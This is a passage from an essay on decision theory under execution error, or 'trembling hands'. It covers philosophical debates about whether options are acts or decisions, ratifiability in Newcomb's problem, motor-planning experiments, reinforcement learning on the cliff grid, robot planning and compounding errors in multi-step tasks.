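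Lapses of memory are harder to account for. Suppose someone decides to flip a switch at noon and forgets. They were able to try, and trying would have been worth just as much, so Pollock's measure gives a forgetful person the same score as a reliable one. This agrees with what he says about the grocery store, but it means his measure still assumes that an agent who has chosen an act, and can try to perform it, will try.

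### Decisions as options

In *Consistency in Choice and Credence* (2012), Brian Hedden argues that an agent's options are decisions. He starts by observing that we can calculate the expected utility of anything, including things nobody can bring about. It would be very good if someone had discovered a cure for cancer two weeks ago, but that doesn't make it something you ought to do now. So a theory of choice has to say what an agent's options are, as well as rank them.

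Hedden's main example is Jane, a hiker who comes to a fast-flowing creek. She is able to ford it, and doing so would be best because she would avoid a detour, but she seriously doubts that she can get across. Hedden thinks it would be bizarre to call her irrational for not fording the creek. Suppose Jane has a twin with exactly the same beliefs and desires who can't get across. It would be strange if Jane ought to ford the creek and her twin ought to turn back, since neither can tell which twin she is. Hedden concludes that an option must be something the agent can do and believes it can do, and that agents with the same beliefs and desires must have the same options.

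He argues that only decisions meet all three requirements. Jane and her twin can make the same decisions, whatever each is physically able to do. The expected utility of deciding to ford the creek also includes the possibility of trying and failing, which the expected utility of fording it leaves out.

If we stick to ordinary acts, the control panel is a harder case than the creek. An agent that slips once in a hundred tries is able to press green and believes that it can. If that makes pressing green an option, its expected utility is again 10, which ignores the slips. The belief requirement excludes acts that the agent seriously doubts it can perform, but not acts that it is almost sure it can perform. Koon (2020) notes in *Options Must Be External* that Hedden later dropped this requirement because he couldn't answer the objection that decision theory can't accommodate uncertainty about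 what one's options are. Evaluating the decision to press green, rather than the act, takes the slips into account, since the 1 per cent chance of hitting red is one of the decision's possible results.

Hedden and Pollock also disagree about the effects of deciding. Hedden imagines someone who would rather stay at home than go to church, but believes that God punishes people who decide to skip church and spares those who oversleep. Hedden thinks this person should count the punishment against deciding to stay at home. The punishment would be irrelevant by Pollock's reasoning about Congress. Hedden's view seems better here. The value of a decision includes everything it leads to, so the value of deciding to run for Congress includes the campaign and any excitement Pollock's wife later feels about it. If she would be angry in the meantime, that is one consideration against running.

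Something similar is true of decisions that the agent won't carry out. In another of Hedden's cases, a professor is invited to write an article. Accepting and writing it would be best, accepting and not writing it would be worst, and the professor expects to procrastinate. Hedden says that the professor ought to decide to decline. Pollock's remark about the grocery store suggests that the expected procrastination shouldn't count. That may be right if the question is which course would be best when followed. But the professor has to answer now, and accepting doesn't ensure that the article will get written. Hedden's approach is therefore a better guide for an agent that knows it forgets or procrastinates.

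### Can a decision fail too?

Decisions aren't infallible either if something outside the agent can block them. Hedden considers a demon, like those in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's well-known examples, that watches your brain and will strike you down if you are about to make a particular decision. He replies that the requirements of rationality don't apply to an agent whose decisions a demon is disrupting.

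Koon objects with a more benign version of the demon. Suppose you can decide to invest your savings, spend them on lottery tickets, or jump into a woodchipper. A guardian angel would stop you from deciding on the woodchipper but doesn't care about your finances. If you buy the lottery tickets, the angel does nothing, and it still seems fair to criticise you for not investing. So the angel removes one option without excusing you from choosing well among the others. Hedden later limited his reply to demons that block the best apparent option. Koon answers that if an imp prevented you from investing, it would still be irrational to choose the woodchipper over the lottery tickets.

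Koon's main argument is more general. For any agent at any moment, there could be a twin in exactly the same mental state who is about to be hit by an unseen bus. Making a decision takes at least a little time, so the twin can't make one and has no options. If agents in the same mental state must have the same options, the original agent has none either. But people obviously do have options. Koon thinks we have to keep the principle that an option must be something the agent can do, since otherwise we would all be failing in our duty to end war this instant. Koon concludes that an agent's options depend partly on the world outside its mind.

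This argument works against Hedden's claim that beliefs and desires fix which decisions are available. Koon then argues that there is little reason to limit options to decisions, and proposes that options are complete combinations of the smallest movements under the agent's conscious control. One argument for this is that people may often know which simple movements they can make better than they know which decisions they can make. But an agent with an unsteady finger can't be sure of making the simple movement. If its options include moving the finger to green, the usual formula again leaves out the misses. So even if decisions aren't perfectly secure, it is better to evaluate the agent's decision, or its attempt, than the movement.

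Wolfgang Schwarz (2020) thinks that treating decisions as options is on the right track but needs a change. In *Objects of Choice*, he first shows that treating fallible acts as options causes another error besides ignoring the possibility of failure. Suppose you are almost certain that your arms aren't paralysed. If you raise your arms, you definitely aren't paralysed, so raising them looks better than keeping them down. But not wanting to be paralysed is no reason to raise your arms, so the formula is wrong to count your ability to move as a benefit of moving.

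Schwarz then argues that ordinary descriptions of decisions also have problems. An expert marksman can hold a rifle in thousands of slightly different ways, and controls which one he uses. "I have decided to shoot at the target" doesn't distinguish between them, and he couldn't describe each one. An agent could also be unsure exactly what it has decided.

Schwarz illustrates his solution with a robot that sends a command to move left. The robot thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that something, such as a slippery floor, will prevent the movement. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey had earlier proposed representing such an option as a gamble, in this case moving left with probability 0.8 and staying put with probability 0.2. If the robot learns that the floor is more likely to be slippery, the probabilities might change to 0.5 each. But Jeffrey's proposal doesn't explain how the robot works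 out which gambles are available. Schwarz suggests giving each internal command a label that doesn't describe any movement. The robot can be certain which label it has chosen, and it learns from experience what usually follows.

These learned probabilities play the same role as an error distribution, but a bare label doesn't specify what the agent meant to do. If the robot chooses a label and stays where it is, then judging by the labels alone, staying put is just one possible outcome of that choice. As Anscombe's shopper shows, an act is a mistake of performance only relative to an intention, so we have to know that the robot was trying to move left before we can call its staying put an error.

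Pollock finds nothing in the classic texts to suggest that the founders of decision theory had only infallible acts in mind. Jeffrey's examples include taking a bottle of red wine to a dinner party, and Savage's include breaking an egg into a bowl. Hedden attributes to Jeffrey and David Lewis the view that people's options are whatever they are able to do, but Schwarz thinks this is a misreading. In a passage that Hedden quotes, Jeffrey describes an option, as a first approximation, as something the agent can be *sure* is true if it wishes. This definition excludes fallible acts, such as Jane's fording the creek, even though Jeffrey's own examples include some.

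### Ratifiability

Jeffrey also used the distinction between choosing an act and performing it. In his original theory, the value of an act depends on how good things are likely to be given that the agent performs it. This causes trouble in Newcomb's problem, where a predictor has put either $1,000,000 or nothing into a closed box. You can take that box alone or together with another box that contains $1,000. The predictor put in the million only if it predicted that you would take one box. Suppose its predictions are right 99 per cent of the time. Taking one box then has a value of 0.99 · $1,000,000 = $990,000, and taking both has a value of 0.01 · $1,001,000 + 0.99 · $1,000 = $11,000. On Jeffrey's original theory, you should therefore take one box. Causal decision theorists object that the money is already in place and that taking both boxes always gets you $1,000 more.

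According to the encyclopedia entry *Jeffrey, Richard Carl*, Jeffrey responded to such challenges in the second edition of *The Logic of Decision* (1983) by proposing that a rational choice should be ratifiable. Skyrms (1990), in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*, informally explains a ratifiable act as one that is "optimal if chosen". To test an act, you suppose that you have decided on it, work out how likely the million is given that decision, and ask whether you would do better to perform a different act.

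| You decide to take | Value of taking one box | Value of taking both |
|---|---|---|
| One box | $990,000 | $991,000 |
| Both boxes | $10,000 | $11,000 |

If you decide on one box, the million is probably there, but you would do better by taking both, so deciding on one box is not ratifiable. If you decide on both, the million is probably missing, and taking only one box would also lose you the $1,000. Deciding on both is therefore the only ratifiable choice.

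The top right cell of the table gives the value of taking both boxes after deciding to take one. If you were certain to do whatever you decided, this combination would have probability zero, and you couldn't calculate its value from your credences. Skyrms similarly points out that once an agent is certain what it will do, the alternatives no longer have a well-defined value in Jeffrey's system. Jeffrey's test therefore works only if you assign some nonzero probability, however small, to deciding on one act and performing another.

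Jeffrey gets the result that the causal theorists want only if the slip is unrelated to the prediction. The table assumes that the predictor forecasts your decision, and that a slip tells you nothing more about the contents of the box. Suppose instead that the predictor forecasts what you will actually do, including any slips. If you decided on one box but took both, the million would probably be missing, and the top right would be $11,000. If you decided on both but took one, the million would probably be there, and the bottom left would be $990,000. One box would then be the ratifiable choice, and both boxes would not.

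Skyrms fills in the table without any slips. He works out how likely each state of the world is given the chosen act, then combines those probabilities with how good the other act's outcome would be in each state. But this requires us to identify states that the agent's acts don't causally influence, and Jeffrey had designed his system to avoid causal concepts. Some problems also have no ratifiable choice. In one of Skyrms's examples, a mean demon predicts which of two acts you will choose and arranges for you to lose 50 or 100 if you perform it. You would lose nothing by performing the other act, so whichever one you choose, you would do better to perform the other.

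### What changing the options achieves

Evaluating attempts or decisions preserves the sufficiency claim, read as a claim about decisions. If the agent has correct values and its credences match the evidence, including the evidence about its own hand, it can work out which button to reach for. Its decision is still rational if its finger then lands on the red button.

However, changing the options still leaves the assumption that agents always decide as their deliberation recommends, even though it no longer assumes that they do what they decide. Schwarz imagines a demon that makes you decide to turn left when it notices that you are about to decide to turn right, and vice versa. You may deliberate faultlessly and still make the worse decision. This is in effect a tremble that occurs before the decision is complete. Schwarz is inclined to set such cases aside and apply decision theory only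 to agents that have full control over their decisions. But the same fault can occur without a demon if we count an instruction as a decision, because the robot that Yu and colleagues describe then decides wrongly whenever it gives the wrong instruction by mistake.

The act reading gains nothing from the change. One could say that the agent at the panel did the right thing after all, because its best option was to reach for green and it reached for green. But that only says that the agent made the right attempt, which was never in dispute. The agent still performed the act of pressing red, and no choice of options can prevent this as long as err(red | green) is above zero. (Whether the agent's duty was to reach for green or to press it is a further question.)

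## What should an agent choose if it knows its hand may slip?

An agent that can't be sure of pressing green can still decide which button to reach for. It should make the attempt with the highest value, counting everything it might press by mistake, which means choosing the act a that maximises

Σₐ′ err(a′ | a) · U(a′)

Here U(a′) is the value of performing a′. This is the ordinary rule of maximising expected utility, except that the agent is also uncertain which action it will perform, whichever it chooses.

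Suppose the agent at the panel hits red 5 per cent of the time when it reaches for green. Reaching for green is then worth 0.95 · 10 + 0.05 · (−100) = 4.5. Reaching for blue is worth 8, because the agent never misses it. So the agent should reach for blue, even though green is the better button to press. If the chance of hitting red is ε, reaching for green is worth 10 − 110ε, which is more than 8 only if ε is below 1/55. An agent that slips once in a hundred tries should still reach for green.

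The 2 in this fraction is what the agent gains by pressing green instead of blue, and the 110 is what it loses by pressing red instead of green. If red were worth −1,000, the limit would be 2/1,010, or about one in 500. Even a very small chance of a slip can change the best choice if the consequences would be bad enough.

Slips don't change the best choice if every act is equally risky to attempt. If the agent at the panel erred 5 per cent of the time and its errors fell evenly on the other buttons, as in the model of Alanqary and colleagues, reaching for green would be worth 0.95 · 10 + 0.025 · 8 + 0.025 · (−100) = 7.2, down from 10 without slips, and reaching for blue would be worth 5.35. Green is still better because the agent is just as likely to hit red when it reaches for blue. With three buttons, green remains the better choice until the error rate reaches two thirds, when the agent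 presses each button equally often whatever it intends.

Foresight can remove part of the loss that a tremble causes. An agent with a steady hand gets 10. One that hits red 5 per cent of the time and ignores this gets 4.5 on average, a loss of 5.5. If it takes the tremble into account, it reaches for blue and gets 8, so foresight removes 3.5 of the loss and leaves 2.

| Chance of hitting red | Value of reaching for green | Best choice | Loss that foresight removes | Loss that remains |
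|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8.9 | green (8.9) | 0 | 1.1 |
| 5% | 4.5 | blue (8) | 3.5 | 2 |
| 10% | −1 | blue (8) | 9 | 2 |

The loss that foresight removes doesn't count against the sufficiency claim, because an agent that suffers it either has a false belief about its own hand or doesn't use what it knows. The remaining loss is what an agent loses to the tremble when its values, beliefs and decision are all correct. This loss is never more than 2, because the agent can always choose blue.

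An agent with an error rate of 1 per cent rationally reaches for green and sometimes hits red, so it is still a counterexample to the act reading. Oddly, a less steady agent with an error rate of 5 per cent is not, because it reaches for blue and always hits it, and so never performs an act that it didn't intend. It does worse than an agent with a steady hand only because it has to choose a less valuable button.

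### When is it best to aim straight at the target?

In many tasks, the agent has to hit a point on a scale instead of choosing among buttons. Suppose a robot has to move t centimetres, and its loss is the square of the distance by which it misses. It aims for a and lands at a + e, where e is a random error with an average of zero and a standard deviation of σ (the square root of the variance). If the size of the error doesn't depend on a, the expected loss is:

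E[(a + e − t)²] = (a − t)² + σ²

The robot's choice affects only (a − t)², which is zero when it aims exactly at the target. The loss of σ² remains wherever it aims. So it should aim where it would with a perfect motor, however large σ² is. Economists call this certainty equivalence. Herbert Simon (1956) and Henri Theil (1957) established it for plans that run over several periods. They showed that if losses are quadratic and the system responds linearly to each decision, a planner can replace every uncertain quantity with its average and still choose the right first step.

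The result no longer holds if larger movements are less accurate. Suppose the standard deviation of the error is k · a, so that it grows in proportion to the distance the robot aims for. The expected loss is now:

(a − t)² + k²a²

Setting the derivative to zero gives 2(a − t) + 2k²a = 0, so the best aim is a = t / (1 + k²), which is short of the target. If t is 70 centimetres and k is 0.2, the robot should aim for about 67.3 centimetres. This reduces its expected loss from 196 to about 188, or by only 4 per cent. If k is 0.5, the best aim is 56 centimetres and the loss falls by 20 per cent. The robot accepts some bias in return for less variance. Someone who saw only that it stopped short on average might wrongly conclude that it had misjudged the distance.

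How much this matters in practice varies. People's timing may also be less consistent over longer intervals, but *Sub-optimality in motor planning is retained throughout 9 days practice* (Ota, Shinya and Kudo, 2016) found that accounting for this changed the best aim only marginally in a task where people had to press a button at the right moment.

A much larger shift is needed when a miss on one side is worse than a miss on the other. Suppose a player gets 100 points for stopping a cursor exactly on a line, loses a point for each millimetre by which it falls short, and gets nothing if it crosses the line. The cursor's stopping points follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, around wherever the player aims. *Competition Rather Than Observation and Cooperation Facilitates Optimal Motor Planning* gives the rule for such cases, which is the rule for the panel with an integral in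 place of the sum. In its notation, the expected gain from aiming at μ is:

G(μ) = ∫ f(x) · N(x | μ, σ²) dx

Here f(x) is the number of points for stopping at x, and N(x | μ, σ²) is the probability density of stopping there. If σ is 10 millimetres, a player who aims at the line crosses it half the time and gets an average of 46 points. The best aim is about 17 millimetres short of the line, for an average of 78. The player therefore recovers 32 of the 54 points lost by aiming at the line with an unsteady hand. Practice could recover some of the rest by reducing σ. If σ is 5 millimetres, the best aim is about 10 millimetres short, for an average of 88.

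### Pointing beside a penalty

Julia Trommershäuser, Laurence Maloney and Michael Landy (2003) tested whether people adjust their aim in this way. *Testing Whether Humans Have an Accurate Model of Their Own Motor Uncertainty* (Zhang, Daw and Maloney, 2013) describes their experiment. Participants touched a screen showing a green circle and a red circle, each about 9 millimetres in radius. Touching the green circle earned 100 points, and touching the red one lost either 100 or 500. A touch where the circles overlapped counted for both, and a touch outside both scored nothing. The circles' centres were 1, 1.5 or 2 radii apart, which, with the two penalties, made six conditions. The participants had to move fast, so they couldn't control exactly where their fingers landed.

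Each aim point is in effect a lottery. For someone whose touches have a standard deviation of 4 millimetres, with a penalty of 500 points for hitting red, one aim point gives a 60.9 per cent chance of hitting only green, a 30.3 per cent chance of hitting the overlap, a 1.3 per cent chance of hitting only red, and a 7.5 per cent chance of missing both. The average result is 0.609 · 100 + 0.303 · (−400) + 0.013 · (−500), or a loss of about 67 points. Aiming further from the red circle reduces the chance of hitting the overlap to 4.6 per cent and gives an average gain of about 44 points, although a third of the touches miss both circles. Aiming even further away reduces the gain to about 35 points, because most touches then miss green.

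People were good at this. They shifted their aim as the payoffs changed, and earned between 92.0 and 106.9 per cent of what the best aim would be expected to earn. Figures above 100 per cent are possible because someone may be lucky over a limited number of touches.

Other experiments have found similar shifts. In *Compensation for Changing Motor Uncertainty*, the red circle could appear above, below, to the left or to the right of the target, and people moved their aim away from it by similar distances in each case. *Risky visuomotor choices during rapid reaching in childhood* compared adults' actual aim points with the ones that would have earned them the most. The line relating the two had a slope of 0.97, close to the slope of 1 that perfect aiming would have produced. But the best aim points accounted for only about half of the variation in the actual ones, so the adults were accurate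 on average, but not every adult was accurate every time.

People can also reduce their error rate by moving more slowly, so an agent may have to choose a speed as well as a target. Dean, Wu and Maloney (2007) studied this choice in *Trading off speed and accuracy in rapid, goal-directed movements*, using targets that lost value steadily until they were worth nothing. Participants had to hit a target before it lost most of its value, but moving too fast made them likely to miss. The overall performance of 13 of the 16 participants was indistinguishable from the best possible.

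The same trade-off can change the best choice at the panel. Suppose reaching slowly would reduce the chance of hitting red from 5 per cent to 1 per cent. Ignoring the delay, a slow reach for green is worth 8.9, while a quick reach for blue is worth 8. The agent should therefore reach slowly for green if the delay reduces the value of doing so by less than 0.9. Because the agent's error rate depends partly on how fast it chooses to reach, an agent that slips because it rushed for no good reason has decided badly.

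### Do people know how unsteady they are?

High winnings don't prove that people know how their own movements scatter. Zhang and colleagues simulated someone in the pointing experiment who knows how widely her touches scatter but is wrong about the pattern. Her touches cluster around her aim point, but she believes they fall evenly across a disc. Her aim is off by less than a millimetre on average, and she still earns 97.0 per cent of the maximum.

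This is because expected winnings change slowly near the best aim. In the game with the line, a player with a σ of 10 who aims 10 millimetres short, rather than the best 17, still averages 73 points instead of 78. People could also do well without calculating anything. *Dissecting Bayes* points out that simpler rules of thumb can come arbitrarily close to the winnings from the full calculation.

Zhang and colleagues therefore tested people's knowledge of their own scatter more directly. Eighteen people first practised hitting a target on a touch screen. Everyone's touches scattered more vertically than horizontally, typically by a factor of 1.44. The participants then saw pairs of shapes, each a rectangle and a circle, and said which shape would be easier to hit. At the end they would try to hit a few of their chosen shapes for money, which gave them a reason to choose carefully.

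Eight of the 18 seemed simply to choose the shape with the larger area. The other ten took their scatter into account, but eight of them chose as if it were the same in every direction. They judged a tall rectangle no easier to hit than a wide one of the same size, although it should have been easier. These people had false beliefs about their own hands, at least when they made judgements of this kind. The task didn't require them to pick an aim point, so someone who judges shapes badly may still aim well.

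Ota and colleagues did ask people to pick their own aim, and gave them much more practice. In their task, 15 people tried to press a button 2.3 seconds after a signal. They got more points the closer they came to that moment, up to 100, but none if they were late. The best plan was to aim slightly early, by an amount that depended on how much the person's timing varied. Each person did 250 trials a day for nine days and saw their timing and score after each one.

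The participants' timing became steadier over the first four days, and their scores rose, but ten of the 15 still aimed suboptimally at the end. Most of those who aimed too close to the deadline on the first day still did so on the last, and most of those who were too cautious stayed that way. The task was not too hard for them. When the penalty for being late was no greater than for being early, so that aiming for the exact moment was best, their average timing on the first day did not differ significantly from the best.

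Ota and colleagues discuss earlier studies that found the same contrast. In a study by Wu and colleagues, people pointing at targets did as well as possible when the best place to aim was inside the target, but not when it was inside the penalty region. In a study by O'Brien and Ahmed, points rose towards an edge and then fell sharply, and most people went too close to the edge. People seem to find it hard to aim at a place where they would rather not land.

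It is less clear what goes wrong. Ota and colleagues describe each person's choices with a utility function U(x) = x^α, where x is the number of points. If α is above 1, a score of 100 is worth more than twice as much as a score of 50, so the person should take more risks to get it. The average α fell from 2.62 on the first day to 1.41 on the last. But the experimenters had asked participants to maximise their total points, which requires an α of 1. A participant who cared more about high scores had the wrong values for the task. Someone who valued the points correctly but underestimated their own scatter would also aim too close to the deadline, so we can't tell from the fitted α which explanation is right.

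On either explanation, foresight would have removed the loss, so it isn't a counterexample to the sufficiency claim. If the participants had a false belief, their evidence didn't support it, because they had seen the results of more than 2,000 of their own attempts. They may instead have had the right values and beliefs but been unable to work out the best aim from them. The fault would then lie in their decision rather than in the hand, which is a problem for the decision reading.

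Showing people their own scatter doesn't seem to solve the problem. *Sub-optimality in motor planning is not improved by explicit observation* reports this for a task in which people quickly moved a pen towards a line and back. *Optimizing motor decision-making through competition with opponents* had people make a similar movement while playing against opponents. They scored more points for getting closer to the line and none if they crossed it. As its title suggests, competition can improve people's aim. In the later study of competition that gave the formula for G(μ), observing or cooperating with someone else did not have the same benefit.

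The kind of feedback people get may also affect how well they aim. Wolf, Belopolsky and Lappe (2026), in *The role of feedback for sensorimotor decisions under risk*, had 120 people look quickly at a bar on a screen. One half of the bar earned points and the other half lost them. Both gains and losses grew towards the middle, where the losses were twice as large as the gains. Some participants saw where their gaze had landed and others saw only their score, either after each movement or as a summary of the last 30. People who saw their score after every movement did best and came closest to the ideal aim, although the summaries of gaze positions contained far more information about scatter.

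This suggests that people improve their aim more by trial and error than by estimating their scatter and calculating from it. But participants in the timing task also saw their score after every attempt, and most never found the best aim. Wolf and colleagues say there is no consensus on whether people can use information about their own variability to choose the best aim. The evidence does support the narrower claim that most people allow for an unsteady hand to some extent, but do so less well when the payoffs are lopsided.

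### The cliff

A learning program can also fail to allow for its own errors. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook *Reinforcement Learning: An Introduction* gives the example of an agent that learns to cross a grid of four rows and twelve columns. It starts in the bottom left corner, its goal is in the bottom right, and the ten squares between them are a cliff. The agent loses one point for each move. If it steps onto the cliff, it loses 100 points and goes back to the start. The shortest safe path goes up one square, along the edge of the cliff and down to the goal, which takes 13 moves.

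The agent keeps an estimate, Q(s, a), of the total points it will get from square s onwards if it makes move a. It makes the move with the highest estimate 90 per cent of the time. The other 10 per cent of the time, it picks one of the four directions at random so that it keeps learning about the alternatives. So at any square, it has a 2.5 per cent chance of going in one particular wrong direction.

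Sutton and Barto compare two ways of updating the estimates. Suppose the agent makes move a in square s, gets reward r, and arrives in square s₂. Both methods move Q(s, a) a little towards a new figure, but they calculate it differently:

Q-learning: r + max_b Q(s₂, b)

Sarsa: r + Q(s₂, a₂)

Q-learning takes the maximum over all the moves b that the agent could make from s₂. In Sarsa, a₂ is the move the agent actually makes next, even if that move is random.

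Q-learning therefore estimates the value of each move as if the agent would play perfectly from then on, and it learns that the best path runs along the edge. That is correct for perfect play, but the agent sometimes slips, and on the way across it passes through eleven squares where one wrong move takes it over the cliff. The chance of getting past all of them is about 0.975¹¹, or 76 per cent, so the agent falls on roughly one crossing in four.

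With Sarsa, the estimates for the squares along the edge include the effect of occasional falls. One time in forty, the next move goes over the cliff, which lowers the average by 2.5 points, not counting the extra moves needed after starting again. So the agent learns a longer path through the upper part of the grid. Going one row higher adds only two moves to the journey, and a single random move can no longer make the agent fall. During learning, the Sarsa agent gets more points per journey than the Q-learning agent.

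The random moves in this example are deliberate, so they aren't execution errors. An agent that stopped making them after it had learned the grid would do better on the shorter path along the edge. If the agent gradually reduces the share of random moves to zero, both methods end up with the shortest path. Sarsa's longer path is right for an agent that will keep making errors.

Q-learning doesn't always ignore errors, either. It ignores them here because the program evaluates acts rather than attempts, crediting each result to the move the agent made. Suppose an agent with a trembling hand means to go right along the edge but goes down and falls. If the program records the move as "down", the agent learns that going down is bad, which doesn't affect its estimate for going right. If the program records the move as "right", the agent learns that trying to go right from this square sometimes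 ends in a fall, and Q-learning will then find a safer path too.

### Planning a whole task

An agent that knows its error rates in advance can work out a safe path without first making mistakes. Yu and colleagues show how a robot can calculate the best plan for a task with many steps. They first move the robot's error probabilities into its model of the world, which turns the problem into one that standard methods can solve. Each goal is a statement about a whole sequence of events, such as that every block will eventually be in its place. A program translates the goal into an automaton, a simple machine that tracks how much of the goal the robot has achieved so far. The planner combines the automaton with the model of the world and looks for the plan that is most likely to complete the goal.

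To find this plan, the planner calculates a value V(s) for each state s, the highest probability of success the robot can have from there. V is 1 if the robot has already reached its goal. For the other states, the planner repeatedly updates V from the values of the states that might come next, until no value changes by more than a tiny amount. A move can therefore get a low value because a mistake might have bad effects several steps later.

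Yu and colleagues also consider a robot that shares its workspace with a person who may move the blocks. They give a probability to each of the robot's errors, but not to what the person does, because they assume that nobody can put a number on it. The planner instead looks for the highest probability of success that the robot can guarantee, whatever the person does:

V(s) = maxₐ Σₐ′ err(a′ | s, a) · min V(s₂)

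The minimum is over all states s₂ that the person could bring about after the robot performs a′. So the planner averages over the robot's slips but assumes the person will bring about the worst of these states.

This assumption can change which choice is best. Suppose a robot can either place the last block of an arch or strengthen the base first, and errs 10 per cent of the time at either task (the figures are invented). If it places the last block correctly, the arch is finished. After an error, its chance of finishing later is 0.9 if the person leaves the blocks alone and 0.5 if they interfere. If it strengthens the base correctly, its chance of finishing is 0.99 without interference and 0.97 with it. If it errs in strengthening the base, the chance is 0.96 in both cases.

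If the person leaves the blocks alone, placing the last block has a 0.9 · 1 + 0.1 · 0.9 = 0.99 chance of success, slightly better than the 0.987 for strengthening the base. If the person interferes, the chances are 0.95 for placing the block and 0.969 for strengthening the base, so the planner would have the robot strengthen the base. If the person turns out to be harmless, this choice lowers the chance of success by only 0.003. In other cases the loss could be much larger, and a plan that treats a helpful colleague as an opponent may then be too cautious.

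Yu and colleagues tested their method on arches of two to six blocks. They limited how many times the person could intervene, because unlimited interference could prevent the robot from ever finishing. In one run with five blocks, the robot meant to put the blue block in the second position but put it in the third. The person then put the red block in the second position, where it didn't belong. The robot removed the red block and, after some more moves, completed the arch.

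The main difficulty was the number of possible arrangements. With five blocks, the scene description allows up to 2³⁰ combinations, more than a billion, but most are physically impossible because they put one block in two places or two blocks in the same place. Removing these and allowing at most three interventions left the model with 1,724 states. A laptop built the model in about 3 seconds and found the best plan in about 46. Raising the limit to eight interventions increased the number of states to 3,879 and the planning time to 347 seconds.

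These results show that the calculation is practical for small tasks. Yu and colleagues report no success rates and don't compare their robot with one that plans as if its hand were steady, so the results don't show how much the calculation helps.

The gain from foresight may be small when the robot can undo its mistakes. Suppose it works alone, can always pick up a misplaced block and try again, and has no deadline. As long as each attempt has some fixed chance of success, it will almost certainly finish the arch eventually. Its errors delay it, but a planner that considers only the probability of success ignores delay. On the cliff, by contrast, the agent loses a point for every move and 100 for a fall. Foresight is most valuable when it steers the agent away from places where a single slip does irreversible damage.

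To undo a mistake, the agent also has to notice it. Yu and colleagues' robot knows where the blocks are after each move. *Reasoning about Discrete and Continuous Noisy Sensors and Effectors in Dynamical Systems* (Belle and Levesque, 2018), by contrast, describes a robot that moves inexactly towards a wall and doesn't observe how far it has gone. Moving can make it less certain how far away the wall is, and a sensor reading can make it more certain, even if the sensor is inexact. Such a robot has to decide when to take a reading as well as where to go.

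## How much damage can a small error rate do?

An agent that slips once in a hundred tries does what it intended 99 per cent of the time, so its slips may look like a minor exception to the sufficiency claim. But most tasks take many steps. If a task has n steps that must all succeed, and each goes wrong with probability ε whatever happened before, the probability of completing it is

(1 − ε)ⁿ

With ε at 1 per cent, the agent completes 90 per cent of ten-step tasks, 37 per cent of 100-step tasks, and fewer than 1 per cent of 500-step tasks. Its chance of completing a task falls below one half when the task reaches 69 steps. To complete 100-step tasks 99 per cent of the time, it could slip only about once in 10,000 steps.

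This makes the act reading of the claim less plausible for long acts. If building an arch is an act, an agent with correct values and beliefs may correctly decide to build one and still usually fail, even though it rarely misplaces a block.

### What happens after an error

The formula applies when a single error ruins the task. If the agent instead notices each error at once and can repeat the step, each step takes 1/(1 − ε) tries on average, and the whole task takes n/(1 − ε). The expected number of extra tries grows in proportion to n, and the agent always finishes eventually.

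It is much worse if each error sends the agent back to the start, as falling off the cliff does in Sutton and Barto's grid. The expected number of tries is then

((1 − ε)⁻ⁿ − 1) / ε

which grows exponentially with n. Saving progress every 100 steps removes most of this cost, because an error can then destroy no more than 100 steps of work. With ε at 1 per cent, the results are:

| After an error, the agent | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
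|---|---|---|
| repeats the step | 101 tries | 1,010 tries |
| goes back to the last multiple of 100 | 173 tries | 1,732 tries |
| goes back to the start | 173 tries | 2.3 million tries |
| can't continue | finishes 37% of the time | finishes 0.004% of the time |

The error rate is the same in all four rows. So we can't estimate the damage from an error rate unless we also know what the agent can undo.

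### The O-ring model

*The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (Kremer, 1993) uses the same multiplication to explain differences in wages. It models production as several tasks, in any of which workers can make mistakes. As the encyclopedia entry *O-Ring Theory* explains, the product has its full value only if every task succeeds, and a firm can't replace one highly skilled worker with several less skilled ones. The theory is named after the O-ring seals that failed and caused the space shuttle Challenger to explode.

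Suppose a product takes ten tasks, each done by a different worker, and any mistake makes it worthless. If each worker succeeds 99 per cent of the time, the product will be sound about 90 per cent of the time, but at 95 per cent each, that falls to about 60 per cent. A small difference in reliability therefore makes a large difference to output, and in Kremer's model wages rise steeply with skill.

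The model also predicts that skilled workers will work together. Suppose each product needs two workers, and there are two workers who succeed with probability 0.9 and two who succeed with probability 0.5. Pairing like with like gives 0.9² + 0.5² = 1.06 sound products on average, while two mixed pairs give 2 · 0.9 · 0.5 = 0.9. Pairing like with like gives more sound products for any two unequal probabilities a and b, because a² + b² is greater than 2ab.

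Kremer argues that the model is consistent with large income differences between countries and with the tendency of firms that pay one occupation well to pay others well too. These patterns could have other causes, so they are only weak evidence for the model. Kremer also defines skilled workers as those who make few mistakes. Some mistakes will come from ignorance rather than slips, and those mistakes don't count against the sufficiency claim.

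### When one error leads to another

The calculations so far assume that an error doesn't make the next one more likely. That assumption is often false, because an error can put an agent in a situation it doesn't know how to handle. In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2010) analysed this problem for programs that learn by copying an expert.

A program might learn to steer a car from recordings of a good driver. The recordings show how to steer in the middle of the lane but not with two wheels on the verge, because the driver never ended up there. In situations the driver encountered, the program makes an error with probability ε. Once an error has taken the car onto the verge, the program may make another at every remaining step.

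If the drive has T steps and the first error comes at the first step, it can lead to T errors in total. If it comes at the second step, it can lead to T − 1, and so on. The chance that the first error comes at any particular step is at most ε, so the expected number of errors is at most

ε · (T + (T − 1) + … + 1) = εT(T + 1) / 2

The worst-case total penalty for errors grows with the square of T, the number of steps. University of Washington lecture slides give the bound in simplified form as J(learner) ≤ J(expert) + εT², where J can be read as the total penalty and ε is the error rate per step. If ε is one in a thousand, a program run for 100 steps would average 0.1 errors if they were independent, but about 5 in the worst case. Over 200 steps, those figures rise to 0.2 and about 19.

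A program that can return to the lane will do much better than this. Ross and Bagnell therefore propose training the learner over several episodes of interaction, so that it also learns from the situations its own errors cause.

Most of the errors in the worst case are not trembles. The program on the verge steers wrongly because it hasn't learned what to do there, and it might make the same error every time. This is closer to a false belief than to a slip. Even the first error may be systematic, since a program that always fails on the same one bend in a hundred has the same average error rate as one that fails at random on 1 per cent of bends. (Whether the errors of language models mostly repeat or mostly scatter is a separate question.)

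But a tremble can also start the sequence. An agent that slips may end up in a situation it has little evidence about, and it may then choose badly even if its beliefs fit the evidence it has. Much of the later damage is then a consequence of the slip, although the later acts are not slips themselves.

### Do AI agents fail at a constant rate?

METR, an organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, has tested many AI agents on tasks of different lengths, measured by how long a skilled person takes to do them. For each agent, it fits a curve that predicts the success rate at each length. The agent's 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which the predicted success rate is 50 per cent.

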